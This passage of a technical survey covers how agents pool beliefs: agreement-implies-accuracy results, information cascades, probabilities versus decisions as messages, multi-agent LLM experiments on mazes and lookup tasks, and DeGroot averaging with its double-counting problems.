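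Agents can still learn the truth under a weaker assumption, that the logarithms of their likelihood ratios are uncorrelated given the state. If *n* such agents have common knowledge of their beliefs, they favour the true state with probability at least 1 − 4*D*/(*n* + *D*), where *D* measures how noisy one observation is. For sensors that are right 70% of the time, *D* is 5.25, so a thousand of them would err at most 2.1% of the time. The agents' beliefs may still be less accurate than the belief they would reach by pooling all their observations. In one of Mossel and colleagues' examples, the agents reach an error rate of about 3/(4*n*), but each has a second bit that it does not reveal, and those bits together would have identified the state with certainty.

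### Agreement without a shared prior

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does not require the parties to share a prior or reason as perfect Bayesians, but it sets a lower target than the pooled belief. Two parties see different data about each case and exchange predictions for a fixed number of rounds before learning the outcome. They aim to predict as well over many cases as the best predictor that uses both parties' data and belongs to a chosen class, such as linear formulas with bounded coefficients.

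Each party also has a class of predictors that use only its own data. The *weak-learning condition* requires that, for every distribution of cases, if some joint predictor has an expected squared error at least *γ* below that of the best constant prediction, then some predictor in one party's own class beats that constant by at least *w*(*γ*). The function *w* is fixed and rises from zero. The party's predictor may be far worse than the joint one, as long as it is slightly better than the constant.

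The parties must also make good use of their own data. If we group the days by a party's prediction and the partner's prediction just before it, no predictor in the party's own class should do noticeably better within any group than the party's prediction. This condition is stronger than conversation calibration, which only rules out improvement from replacing the prediction with a different constant.

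Given these two requirements, agreement leads to accuracy. A long enough conversation includes a round in which the parties' predictions nearly match on most days. If a joint predictor could improve on 60% across the days when both parties predicted 60%, then by the weak-learning condition one party could also improve on it using only its own data. But that party has already made all such improvements, so the joint predictor has no advantage on those days. Later rounds cannot make the predictions much worse.

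The condition allows some complementary evidence. Suppose two sensors are used to predict whether a machine is running. One measures the air temperature in the room, and the other measures the machine's surface, which is slightly warmer than the air when the machine is running. The air temperature alone is uninformative, so the first sensor's best initial prediction is a constant. The surface temperature alone is a weak clue, but the difference between the two readings shows whether the machine is running. After the second sensor reports its prediction, the air temperature becomes informative, since among days with the same surface temperature, cooler air means that more heat came from the machine. Collina and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that interaction is necessary, because no formula that only combines the parties' best separate predictions can match the joint predictor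 in such a case.

Linear formulas satisfy the condition. So does any joint class whose predictors add a bounded function of one party's data to a bounded function of the other's, if each party can also scale its function down and add a constant. If the joint predictor improves on a constant, the sum of its two parts must be correlated with the outcome, so at least one part must be too. If each part has size at most *C*, then *w*(*γ*) is *γ*²/(16*C*²). With *C* equal to 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 guarantees a separate improvement of only 0.000625.

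In the example of the two random bits, agents can meet the lower target without learning anything. No linear formula in the two bits predicts whether they differ better than a constant 50% does, so agents who both say 50% match the best linear predictor and meet the guarantee. Adding a predictor that compares the bits to the joint class would break the weak-learning condition. Collina and colleagues prove that this kind of argument needs that condition. Whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which neither party alone can improve on the shared predictions but a joint predictor can.

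The result also applies to Bayesians with any correct common prior. After *K* rounds, their expected squared error exceeds that of the best bounded linear formula by at most a constant times *CK*^(−1/6). Halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The algorithms are efficient whenever each party can learn efficiently from its own data. The paper reports no experiments, and it assumes that both parties take part honestly.

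### Markets as conversations

A market price can serve as a public belief. If a contract pays $1 when an event occurs, a trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies can expect to profit by buying. Trading stops when nobody disagrees with the price, so asking whether prices are accurate is similar to asking whether agents who agree are right.

Michael Ostrovsky showed in 2012 that in a market with strategic traders, the price of a contract converges to the value implied by all the traders' information if the contract is "separable". Frongillo and colleagues describe this as an "agreement implies accuracy" result. A contract is not separable if, under some prior, its value is uncertain but every trader expects the same value whatever they observe. For example, a contract that pays out if two random bits differ is not separable, and its price can stay at 50 cents.

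Traders may also gain by waiting. Kong and Schoenebeck analyse a market that pays each trader according to how much its trade improved the forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale, so a trader's expected payment equals the number of bits of information it adds. Suppose Alice can trade before and after Bob, and traders may withhold information but do not lie. If they hold the readings of two 70% sensors and the prior is even, Alice's reading adds 0.119 bits before Bob trades and 0.100 after, so she should reveal it at once. If they hold the two random bits, Alice's bit adds nothing before Bob reveals his and one full bit afterwards, so she should wait. Honest beliefs may therefore fail to reveal complementary evidence, and self-interested traders also have a reason to withhold it.

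### How common is complementary evidence?

Data on expert forecasts suggest that experts' evidence mostly overlaps. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the effect of overlap with a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. An expert who has seen one flip land heads puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined evidence still gives 2/3, but if they saw separate flips that both landed heads, it gives 3/4. The less the evidence overlaps, the further one should push the average forecast away from the prior.

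One can measure this push as a multiple of the experts' average change in log-odds. The right multiple is 1 if the experts all have the same evidence, and equals the number of experts if their evidence is independent given the outcome. Neyman reports that a multiple of 2 works well on real forecasts, which suggests that the experts' evidence overlaps heavily, although some extra push could also help if experts state their beliefs too cautiously.

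However, such data cannot show how often evidence is complementary. Two agents who each held one of the two random bits would both forecast 50%, and no one could tell from their forecasts that they had missed anything. To detect the loss, someone would have to compare the combined forecasts with a forecast made from the combined evidence. None of the works discussed here does this with real data.

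Agents that measure the same thing with separate errors tend to hold substitutes, while agents that observe different parts of the world are more likely to hold complements. Kong and Schoenebeck show that when two observations are independent, learning one never reduces the information, in bits, that the other gives about what the agents are trying to predict. Robots that explore different rooms often make independent observations. If one robot has seen the number on a key and the other has seen the number on a drawer, neither may be able to tell alone whether the key fits.

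Whether the robots' information satisfies rectangle substitutes still depends on the question. Suppose they want to know how many cups are in the house, and the numbers in their two areas are unrelated. Under squared error, each robot's count is worth the same whether or not the other's is known, which just satisfies the condition. If they ask instead whether the total is odd, and each count is equally likely to be odd or even, the problem is the same as the one with two random bits.

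Complementary evidence also does not always lead to false agreement. If the robots ask whether both of their switches are up, the switches are complements, because the second is worth more (0.125) than the first (0.0625). But a robot announces 0% if its switch is down and 50% if it is up, so its first announcement reveals its switch.

Even the original example depends on each switch being up exactly half the time. If each is up 51% of the time, a robot whose switch is up puts the chance that the switches differ at 49%, and one whose switch is down puts it at 51%. A listener who knows the prior can infer the switch's position from either number. If each switch is up 50.1% of the time, a listener can still infer the position from an exact belief, but robots that round to whole percentages will both say 50% and learn nothing from each other.

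## What must the messages carry?

The robots that round to whole percentages fail because two different beliefs produce the same message, "50%". A decision is a much coarser message, since it reduces a belief to one of a few options. Agents who see only each other's decisions can waste almost all of their evidence, even if they all reason correctly.

### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose between restaurants A and B, one after another. Everyone starts from a 51% chance that A is better, and each person has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip from that choice. If the second person's own tip favours B, the two tips cancel out, which leaves the original 51% chance that A is better. So the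 second person goes to A with either tip, and the third learns nothing from that choice. The third person and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the second. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

This is an *information cascade*, in which agents copy earlier decisions regardless of what they have privately observed, so their own decisions add no new information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the term in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

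Suppose that two options are equally likely to be the right one and that each agent's private observation is right with probability 2/3. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own observation. The first agent does what its observation suggests. So does the second, because a conflicting observation would leave it undecided. The first two decisions therefore reveal both observations, and there are three possibilities:

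- Both are right, with probability 4/9. A third agent with a contrary observation is outvoted two to one, so it copies, and so does everyone after it.
- Both are wrong, with probability 1/9. Everyone copies the wrong decision.
- They conflict, with probability 4/9. They cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh.

The process repeats until a pair agrees, and a pair that agrees is wrong with probability (1/9)/(5/9), or 1/5. A longer line does not reduce this figure. There is a 98% chance that a cascade has started by the time ten agents have decided, and on average only 3.6 agents reveal what they observed. An endless line is wrong 20% of the time, slightly less often than five agents who pool their observations and take the majority view (21%), but more often than seven (17%). In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, undecided agents toss a coin. The chance of a wrong cascade is then 2/7,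 because the second agent may have agreed with the first only because of a coin toss.

The agents in a cascade are perfectly calibrated. They know that the cascade rests on a lead of two observations, which gives odds of 4 to 1, so they believe they are right with probability 80%. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior* that they do not grow more confident as more agents decide, because they understand that the later decisions add no information.

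Cascades are therefore easy to break. If someone publishes a single contrary observation of ordinary quality, the lead drops to one and the next agent follows its own observation, even if a million agents before it copied.

Giving the first agent slightly better information can make errors more likely, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* explains. If everyone knows that the first agent's observation is a little more reliable than the others', the second agent never faces a tie between its own observation and the first agent's choice. It copies the first agent, as does everyone after it, and the chance of error rises from 1/5 to almost 1/3. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to the senior ones.

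Wolitzky describes another remedy, in which every hundredth agent sees no earlier decisions and everyone knows which agents these are. These agents must act on their own observations, so each of their decisions reveals one observation. By the time 10,000 agents have decided, the rest can count a hundred independent observations, and the majority of these is almost certain to be right. The isolated agents, whom Wolitzky calls "sacrificial lambs", are still wrong a third of the time.

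### More options and stronger evidence

Giving agents more options can make their choices reveal less. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives an example in which agents guess a number whose true value is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the truth. Each agent's observation is right 70% of the time. If agents can only choose 0 or 1, the first agent follows its observation and expects a penalty of 0.3. If they can also choose 0.5, the first agent chooses 0.5 regardless of its observation, because the penalty is then certain to be 0.25. Every later agent does the same, so nobody learns anything from the others' choices.

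With five evenly spaced options, the first agent chooses 0.75 or 0.25, which reveals its observation, and the typical error of the eventual cascade falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if the observations are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three, because the options are about two percentage points apart and the one nearest to 51% is still 50%.

Whether agents learn the truth depends on how strong a private observation can be. Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that agents who all want the same thing can settle on a wrong decision if and only if the strength of their private observations is limited. In one example from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, each agent observes a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the likelihood ratio is (1/2 + *s*)/(3/2 − *s*), which is never more than 3 to 1 in either direction.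 Once the evidence from earlier decisions is stronger than 3 to 1, no observation can outweigh it, and a cascade begins.

In the other example, the ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*), which has no upper limit. An observation of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 to 1, and 0.9999 gives 9,999 to 1. An agent will eventually receive evidence strong enough to depart from a wrong run, however long the run has lasted. The other agents know that only very strong evidence could have caused the departure, so they change their minds too. But such observations may be so rare that the expected wait for the last wrong decision is infinite.

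Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can stop when agents want different things. An observer may not know whether someone chose an option because of evidence or taste. In what they call confounded learning, agents keep using their private evidence and their decisions keep splitting between two options, but no one can learn any longer from the record of these decisions which state is true.

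### Agents who decide repeatedly

When agents decide one after another in a line, each acts only once. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies agents who act repeatedly. In every period, each agent gets a new private observation, makes a decision, and then sees what everyone else decided. Each agent would eventually learn the truth on its own, so the remaining question is how much faster it learns by watching others.

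The chance that a lone agent is wrong after *t* periods shrinks roughly as e^(−*rt*), where *r* depends on the quality of its observations. If *n* agents share every observation, the chance shrinks roughly as e^(−*nrt*), so a hundred agents learn a hundred times as fast as one. But if they share only their decisions, the speed of learning has a limit, however many agents there are. If the noise in the observations is normally distributed, the limit is 4*r*, so four agents who share their observations will eventually be wrong less often than a million who share only their decisions.

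This happens because a wrong consensus, once formed by chance, lasts a long time. Every agent's own observations soon point to the right answer, but each agent also sees the others sticking with the consensus and correctly treats this as evidence that the others' observations support it. No agent departs from the consensus until its own evidence outweighs what it infers from the others. Harel and colleagues proved that when such a consensus has lasted long enough, it is almost certain that every member privately has strong evidence against it.

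The effect can appear as early as the second period. Suppose the group gets larger while each agent's observations get noisier, so the total evidence per period stays the same. In a very large group, everyone will almost certainly follow the first period's majority for any fixed number of periods. The group is then right at most 84% of the time. If the agents pooled nine periods of observations, they would be right 99.9% of the time.

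These results assume that agents care only about their current decision. Agents who wanted to inform others could encode information in their decisions. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) extends the limit to networks in which agents see only their neighbours.

### What probabilities add

The people choosing restaurants could have avoided their mistake by announcing probabilities. Suppose that each tip is right 2/3 of the time. After the first person goes to A, the second puts the chance that A is better at 81% if their own tip favours A, and at 51% if it favours B. The second person chooses A either way, but a third person who hears "51%" knows that the second tip favoured B. Each later announcement would reveal another tip in the same way.

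Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a harder problem in which one agent's evidence is meaningless without the other's. There are three independent bits, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. They want to know whether the answer to some question is yes, and the probability of this is

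1/2 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

Alice speaks first. The last two terms depend on Bob's bit, so for her they average to zero, and she announces 70% if *b*₁ is +1 or 30% if it is −1. Bob reads *b*₁ from this number, combines it with his own bit, and adds or subtracts 15 points. Alice then reads *b*₂ from his number and adds or subtracts the last 10 points, which gives the pooled belief.

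The table shows what happens when the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The third column shows how much the expected squared error exceeds the pooled belief's, averaged over all possible bits.

| Speaker | Probability sent | Excess squared error | Decision sent, if they exchange only decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | 0.0325 | Yes |
| Bob | 55% | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Alice | 45% | 0 | Yes |

If they exchange only decisions, Alice's "yes" still reveals *b*₁. But Bob's belief is then either 85% or 55%, so he says "yes" whatever his bit is. Alice learns nothing and repeats her "yes". Shi and colleagues prove that, for any number of bits, decisions reveal only the first bit if the first weight is larger than the second.

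With these weights, the agents decide against their pooled evidence whenever *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1, which is a quarter of the time. This lowers their accuracy only slightly, because the pooled belief in those cases is 45% or 55%. Agents who exchange decisions are right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for agents who exchange probabilities.

The method works because each announcement depends on the speaker's evidence. If the first and third weights were zero, this would be the problem of the two random bits, and Alice and Bob would both say "50%". Precision matters too. If each weight is half the one before, starting at 0.25, then by the tenth round the two numbers a speaker might announce are only 0.1 percentage points apart. Rounding would usually hide that difference, though by then there is almost nothing left to learn.

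### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Suppose Bob is too cautious and reports every probability halfway between his true belief and 50%. If Alice's first announcement was 70%, his belief is 85% or 55%, so he reports 67.5% or 52.5%. Alice does not know this and expects to hear 85% or 55%. Both possible reports are closer to 55%, so she always concludes that his bit is −1 and is wrong half the time.

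Bob's reports still contain all the information, since 67.5% always means 85%. Someone with a record of past conversations and their outcomes could work this out and correct the number before Alice sees it. If Bob also leans towards whatever Alice said last, the correction must account for her message. Shi and colleagues prove that the right correction recovers the exact belief for any such bias, as long as different beliefs still lead to different reports. The corrected reports also satisfy conversation calibration.

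The researchers then tested this with language models in mazes. Each maze is a six-by-six grid with one correct path from the top left to the bottom right. Two agents each see a different half of the squares. They exchange four rounds of messages before every move, and one wrong move ends the attempt. The shortest possible path has ten moves, so even agents that choose correctly 90% of the time would finish at most about 35% of the mazes.

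Shi and colleagues first trained small neural networks. Those that exchanged probabilities improved over the four rounds, while those that exchanged moves did not. The team then tested four language models without special training (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4) on 30 mazes with ten attempts each. Stating probabilities instead of a move helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, but it did not help the other three models and sometimes made their results worse.

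Correcting the stated probabilities helped all four models. The researchers trained a small network on 100 other mazes to adjust each report, and after four rounds the mean success rate was at least double the rate with uncorrected probabilities. It was still far below the specially trained networks' rate.

It is less clear that better communication of uncertainty caused the improvement. Because of where the mazes start and end, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a crude rule that replaced any report favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained correction, so avoiding rare moves probably produced much of the gain. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds.

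Another way to get a model's probabilities is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but it needed ten times as many responses. It did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers agreed with each other more often than they were right.

### How much a probability leaves out

No correction can recover evidence that a probability never contained. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a formula for the amount that is missing. Let *Y* be the outcome, *U* all the private observations, *S* the information that everyone shares, and *P* the list of probabilities that the agents would report if they reasoned perfectly. The loss is

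I(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*),

the average number of bits that the observations would still add for someone who already knows the shared information and every agent's probability. It is one bit for the two random bits.

The loss is zero if the private observations are independent given the outcome and the shared information. The listener must still avoid counting the shared information more than once. For *n* agents, the correct rule is

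pooled odds = product of the agents' odds ÷ (odds from the shared information)^(*n* − 1).

Suppose three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors report a fault in a machine. The agents also all know that an inspection, which is right 75% of the time, found a fault. With even prior odds, the inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and each agent's alarm raises its odds to 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, a probability of 97%.

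Chu and Shen tested this with two language models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Both models' reports, combined by this rule, gave the pooled belief in all 32 cases. The average penalty was 0.63 bits, the lowest possible. It was 0.74 bits when the probabilities were averaged and 0.81 when the odds were multiplied without the correction, so double counting did more harm than averaging in this test.

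Their second task was to decide whether a product meets a customer's order. One agent knows which connector, capacity and temperature rating the order requires, and another knows what the product has. When the agents reported probabilities, the combined answer was right in 44 of 60 cases. Always answering "no" would score about as well, because only about 28% of all possible pairs are compatible. When a program instead copied the specifications to a model that made the final decision, that model was right in all 60 cases. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the earlier errors came from the form of the message.

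Chu and Shen tested the formula with a task in which two agents each have a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code. Whether the bits match is a further clue that neither agent's probability can convey. They varied the reliability of the clues so that the predicted loss ranged from zero to one bit. With Qwen3.5-27B, the measured loss was within 0.03 bits of the prediction in all nine settings. The smaller model deviated more because it made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in using the full evidence.

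### Asking before telling

Sending facts avoids this loss, but the sender has to know which facts matter. Chu and Shen call this *selection*. They distinguish it from *sufficiency*, which is whether the message's form can carry the necessary evidence, and from *utilisation*, which is whether the receiver uses that evidence correctly.

Their test of selection is a lookup task. One agent has a repair manual that lists 16 or 64 error codes and whether each one means the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code the machine is showing. If the agent with the manual does not know the code, it must send enough information to cover every code, which takes about 64 bits for 64 codes. If the other agent first sends the code, which takes six bits, a one-bit reply is enough.

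The experiment limited messages to 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A program that sent entries in order could fit only seven, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. Qwen3.5-27B gave the right answer in 74 cases, many by guessing. When the agents asked first, it was right in all 100. It was also right in all 100 without asking when the holder of the manual already knew the code, so asking helped because the holder then knew which entry to send.

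Language models that chose which entries to send without knowing the code did slightly worse than the program. Qwen3.5-27B sent about five entries on average, although there was room for seven, and got 69 answers right. A similar problem arose in the compatibility task when agents took turns. The first speaker's instructions suggested sending at most two facts, although the order had three relevant ones, and the larger model's score fell from 60 to 53. Choosing what to share is also the difficulty in hidden-profile tests, where a group can find the right option only by combining facts that different members know.

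The advantage of asking first also depends on how the agents write their messages. Chu and Shen compressed the manual into a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries. Even a 64-entry manual then fit within the limit, and the model answered every sampled question correctly without anyone asking first.

With 1,024 entries, the compressed manual needed up to 251 tokens. The researchers raised the limit to 256 so that the whole table arrived, but Qwen3.5-27B gave the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. Nothing was missing from the message, so in the other three cases the model had failed to use what it received. When its reasoning limit was raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right from the same message.

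Asking first also scored 25 out of 25, with only 28 tokens of messages per case. But it took three calls to the model instead of one, and about eight times as much total computation as reading the compressed table with the smaller reasoning allowance.

Agents must also send the request. Gemma-4-E4B, a model from another family, failed to send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right, slightly fewer than the 37 when the program sent entries in order. It answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry arrived.

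### Why more text failed in the mazes

Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano exchange their full responses in the mazes, including any explanation they gave. Success was close to zero, well below that with corrected probabilities. The agents sent different things in this experiment than in Chu and Shen's, so the result does not necessarily contradict Chu and Shen's finding that facts work better than probabilities.

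In Chu and Shen's tests, a program copied the chosen facts exactly, in short numbered entries, and the receiver had to answer one question. In the mazes, the agents wrote whatever they liked, so a response might not list the squares its author could see. The receiver had to extract any useful details, combine them with its own map and plan a route. The prompt also included an instruction to hurry. The poor results could therefore come from selection, utilisation or both, and we can't tell which from success rates alone.

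The comparison also favoured the corrected probabilities because the correction had learned from 100 solved mazes that the correct move is almost always down or right. The agents exchanging full responses had no such help.

A program that copied the 18 squares one agent can see into the other's map would match Chu and Shen's method more closely. The second agent would then have the whole maze, and GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it has the whole map. Shi and colleagues did not test this, so their results show that a model's full response can be a poor way to send facts, not that probabilities work better than facts in mazes.

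Copying all the evidence is practical for 18 squares, but often not for larger amounts. Shi and colleagues give the example of coding agents that have read different files from a repository too large for any one of them. An agent could not usefully send every file it has read, and if it sent only its probability that a program will work, it might leave out the detail another agent needs. It could still answer a question about a particular function, if the other agent knew to ask.

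## What goes wrong when agents average each other's beliefs?

To learn properly from a message, an agent has to work out what evidence the sender had and which of it came from others. Under the DeGroot rule, which Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, agents skip this step and average their beliefs with the same weights in every round.

### The rule and the conditions for consensus

Let *p*ᵢ(*t*) be agent *i*'s belief after *t* rounds, and let *T*ᵢⱼ be the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If we write the beliefs as a column *p*(*t*) and the weights as a matrix *T* with one row per agent, the rule is

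*p*(*t*) = *T* *p*(*t* − 1), and therefore *p*(*t*) = *T*^*t* *p*(0).

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give two conditions that together guarantee a consensus from any starting beliefs:

- Every agent pays attention to every other, either directly or through a chain of agents. Two groups that ignore each other could each settle on a different belief.
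- The lengths of the loops in the network have no common divisor greater than 1. If two agents simply adopt each other's beliefs, the only loop has length 2, and they swap beliefs forever.

In a connected network, the second condition holds if at least one agent gives some weight to its own belief, because that creates a loop of length 1.

### How to compute influence

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting beliefs. An agent's *influence weight* is the share that its starting belief has in this average. If we write these shares as a row *s*, the consensus is *s* *p*(0). One round of averaging turns *p*(0) into *T* *p*(0) without changing where the agents will end up, so *s* *p*(0) must equal *s* *T* *p*(0) for any starting beliefs. Hence

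*s* = *sT*, with the entries of *s* adding up to 1.

For a single agent, this means *s*ᵢ is the sum of *s*ⱼ*T*ⱼᵢ over all agents *j*, so an agent is influential if influential agents give it a lot of weight.

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* treats the process as a random walk. The walk starts at any agent and repeatedly steps to one of the agents that the current agent listens to, with probabilities equal to the weights. An agent's influence is the long-run share of steps that the walk spends at that agent.

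*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) uses a network of four people who each take a plain average of the beliefs they can see.

| Person | Averages the beliefs of | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 16/42 (38%) |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3/42 (7%) |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 8/42 (19%) |
| 4 | 1, 3 and 4 | 15/42 (36%) |

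Person 4's influence is half of person 1's, plus a quarter of person 3's, plus a third of its own. In units of 1/42, that is 8 + 2 + 5 = 15, which matches the table. Persons 3 and 4 each have two other people listening to them, but person 4 has almost twice the influence because one of its listeners is person 1, whom everybody listens to.

If all listening is mutual and each agent takes a plain average, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of beliefs it averages.

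### The speed of agreement

An eigenvector of *T* is a pattern of beliefs that a round of averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If all agents have the same belief, averaging changes nothing, so that pattern has an eigenvalue of 1. Under the two conditions for consensus, every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the patterns of disagreement fade, and the one with the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, fades slowest. When the number of rounds *t* is large, the remaining disagreement is roughly proportional to |λ₂|^*t*, and the time needed to reach any given level of agreement is roughly proportional to −1/log|λ₂|.

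Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Each agent gives 99.5% of its weight to its own group, spread evenly, and 0.5% to the other. Each round multiplies the gap between the groups' average beliefs by λ₂ = 0.99, so the gap takes about 460 rounds to shrink to 1% of its original size. If λ₂ were 0.5, it would take seven rounds.

Because the agents use the same weights for every topic, the pattern of disagreement that is slowest to fade eventually dominates on every topic. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, conclude that opinions on separate issues come to lie along a single left–right spectrum. In the example above, an agent's group would be enough to predict which side it takes on every topic.

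### When does a large crowd find the truth?

Golub and Jackson assume that each starting belief is the true value plus independent noise that averages to zero and has a variance of at least some fixed positive level. They prove that as the network grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

The proof is short if all the starting beliefs have the same variance, *σ*². The variance of the consensus is then *σ*² times the sum of the squared influence weights. This sum is at least the square of the largest weight and, because the weights add up to 1, at most the largest weight. So the variance goes to zero exactly when the largest weight does.

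A star network fails this test. The centre gives half its weight to itself and divides the rest equally among *n* outer agents, each of which splits its weight equally between itself and the centre. If the centre's influence is *s*, then *s* = *s*/2 + (1 − *s*)/2, so *s* is 1/2. Each outer agent has an influence of 1/(2*n*). The variance of the consensus, as a multiple of one agent's, is

1/4 + *n* × (1/(2*n*))² = 1/4 + 1/(4*n*).

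The variance of the consensus never falls below a quarter of a single observation's variance, however many agents join. With 10,001 agents, the consensus is slightly less accurate than the average of four independent observations, whereas pooling all the observations would reduce the variance to about 1/10,000 of a single observation's.

The agents' behaviour would not reveal the problem. In the star, λ₂ is 1/2, so disagreement halves every round regardless of the number of agents. The two groups that needed 460 rounds reach a much more accurate consensus, the pooled estimate, because all their members have equal influence. Golub and Jackson show that speed of convergence and accuracy are unrelated in general, since a network can have either one without the other.

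Giving the centre less weight does not necessarily reduce its influence. If each outer agent gives the centre a weight of *a*, and the centre gives the outer agents a total weight of *b*, then the centre's influence is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When both weights are 1%, its influence is still 1/2. If the outer agents give the centre 1% but the centre gives them 50%, its influence falls to about 2%.

An agent can also dominate when few others listen to it directly. Suppose the agents stand in a line, and each gives 90% of its weight to the agent in front and 10% to the one behind. The agent at the front gives the 90% to itself. Only one other agent listens to it directly, but in a long line its influence is 89%, because each agent gives most of its weight to the one in front, so the front agent's belief spreads down the line.

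Golub and Jackson prove that two properties together rule out such failures. The first is balance, which requires that no small group receive vastly more weight from the rest of the network than it gives back. The star lacks this property. The second requires sufficiently large groups to spread at least a minimum share of their weight over the wider network. The line is balanced but lacks this second property.

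These conditions are for truth learning, which is easier to achieve than matching the pooled estimate. Suppose all listening is mutual, and half the agents average two beliefs each while the other half average ten. The largest influence weight shrinks as the network grows, so the consensus approaches the truth. But its variance is 44% higher than that of the pooled estimate at every network size, so a thousand such agents do only as well as 692 who pool their observations. For a group of fixed size with equally reliable observations, DeMarzo and colleagues proved that the consensus matches the pooled estimate only if the weights placed on each agent, including the weight it places on itself, add up to 1.

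### Double counting

Averaging can be exactly right in the first round. If the noise is normally distributed, an agent should weight each observation by its precision (1 divided by its variance). For equally reliable observations, this is a plain average. Reusing the same weights in later rounds is a mistake because the neighbours' beliefs already contain one another's evidence. DeMarzo and colleagues call this failure to account for repetition *persuasion bias*. It gives well-connected agents more influence than their evidence justifies.

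The centre of the star above also makes a different mistake by favouring its own observation from the start. Taking a plain average of all the beliefs it sees would remove this mistake. With 100 outer agents, the centre would then reach the pooled estimate after one round, with about 1% of the error variance of one observation.

In the second round, the centre receives 100 reports, and its own original observation makes up half of each. It treats the reports as new evidence, so that observation's share of its belief jumps from 1% to 50%, and the belief's error variance rises to 0.25. In the eventual consensus, the centre has an influence of 34% and the error variance is 0.12. The centre should have ignored the second-round reports, which contained nothing new, and the outer agents should have copied the centre.

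Repeatedly multiplying odds is even more dangerous, because it also inflates confidence. Suppose two sensors each reach odds of 7 to 3 that a machine has a fault. They exchange odds and multiply them, which correctly gives about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. If they exchange and multiply their new odds, they reach 97%, and a third round brings them to 99.9%, although they still have only the two original readings.

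*Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) studies agents who tell each other how confident they are and combine beliefs by Bayes' rule, but wrongly assume that their neighbours' beliefs are independent. Under mild conditions, the agents reach a consensus that depends on both each agent's position in the network and how informative its observation was. Communicating confidence therefore gives well-informed agents more influence, but agents in central positions still have an advantage.

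### Tagging and subtracting

The most direct way to prevent double counting is to label each piece of evidence with its origin:

1. The agent that makes an observation gives it a unique tag, such as the name of the sensor and the time.
2. Agents send tagged observations instead of beliefs, and pass on the tags with anything they forward.
3. A receiver discards any observation whose tag it already has.
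4. It computes its belief from the original prior and the remaining observations.

Repetition is then harmless, but messages get longer as evidence accumulates. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record in which AI systems store each claim with its evidence. A receiver could search these records for repeated sources, although Chang and Chang designed them mainly for auditing and have not yet tested how well they work.

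If agents prefer to send only estimates, a receiver can subtract the part that two estimates have in common. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be estimates with precisions *k*₁ and *k*₂, and let *x*₀ be the estimate from their shared evidence, with precision *k*₀. If the rest of their evidence is independent, the combined estimate is

*x* = (*k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ − *k*₀*x*₀)/(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − *k*₀).

Suppose four agents, A to D, stand in a row and measure a temperature as 20, 22, 27 and 29 degrees. Each can talk only to its immediate neighbours. After one round of plain averaging, A's estimate is 21, from two observations, and C's is 26, from three. B hears both estimates and knows that each includes its own reading of 22, so it subtracts that reading once and calculates (2 × 21 + 3 × 26 − 22)/4 = 24.5, the average of all four readings. Without the subtraction, it would count its own reading twice and get 24.

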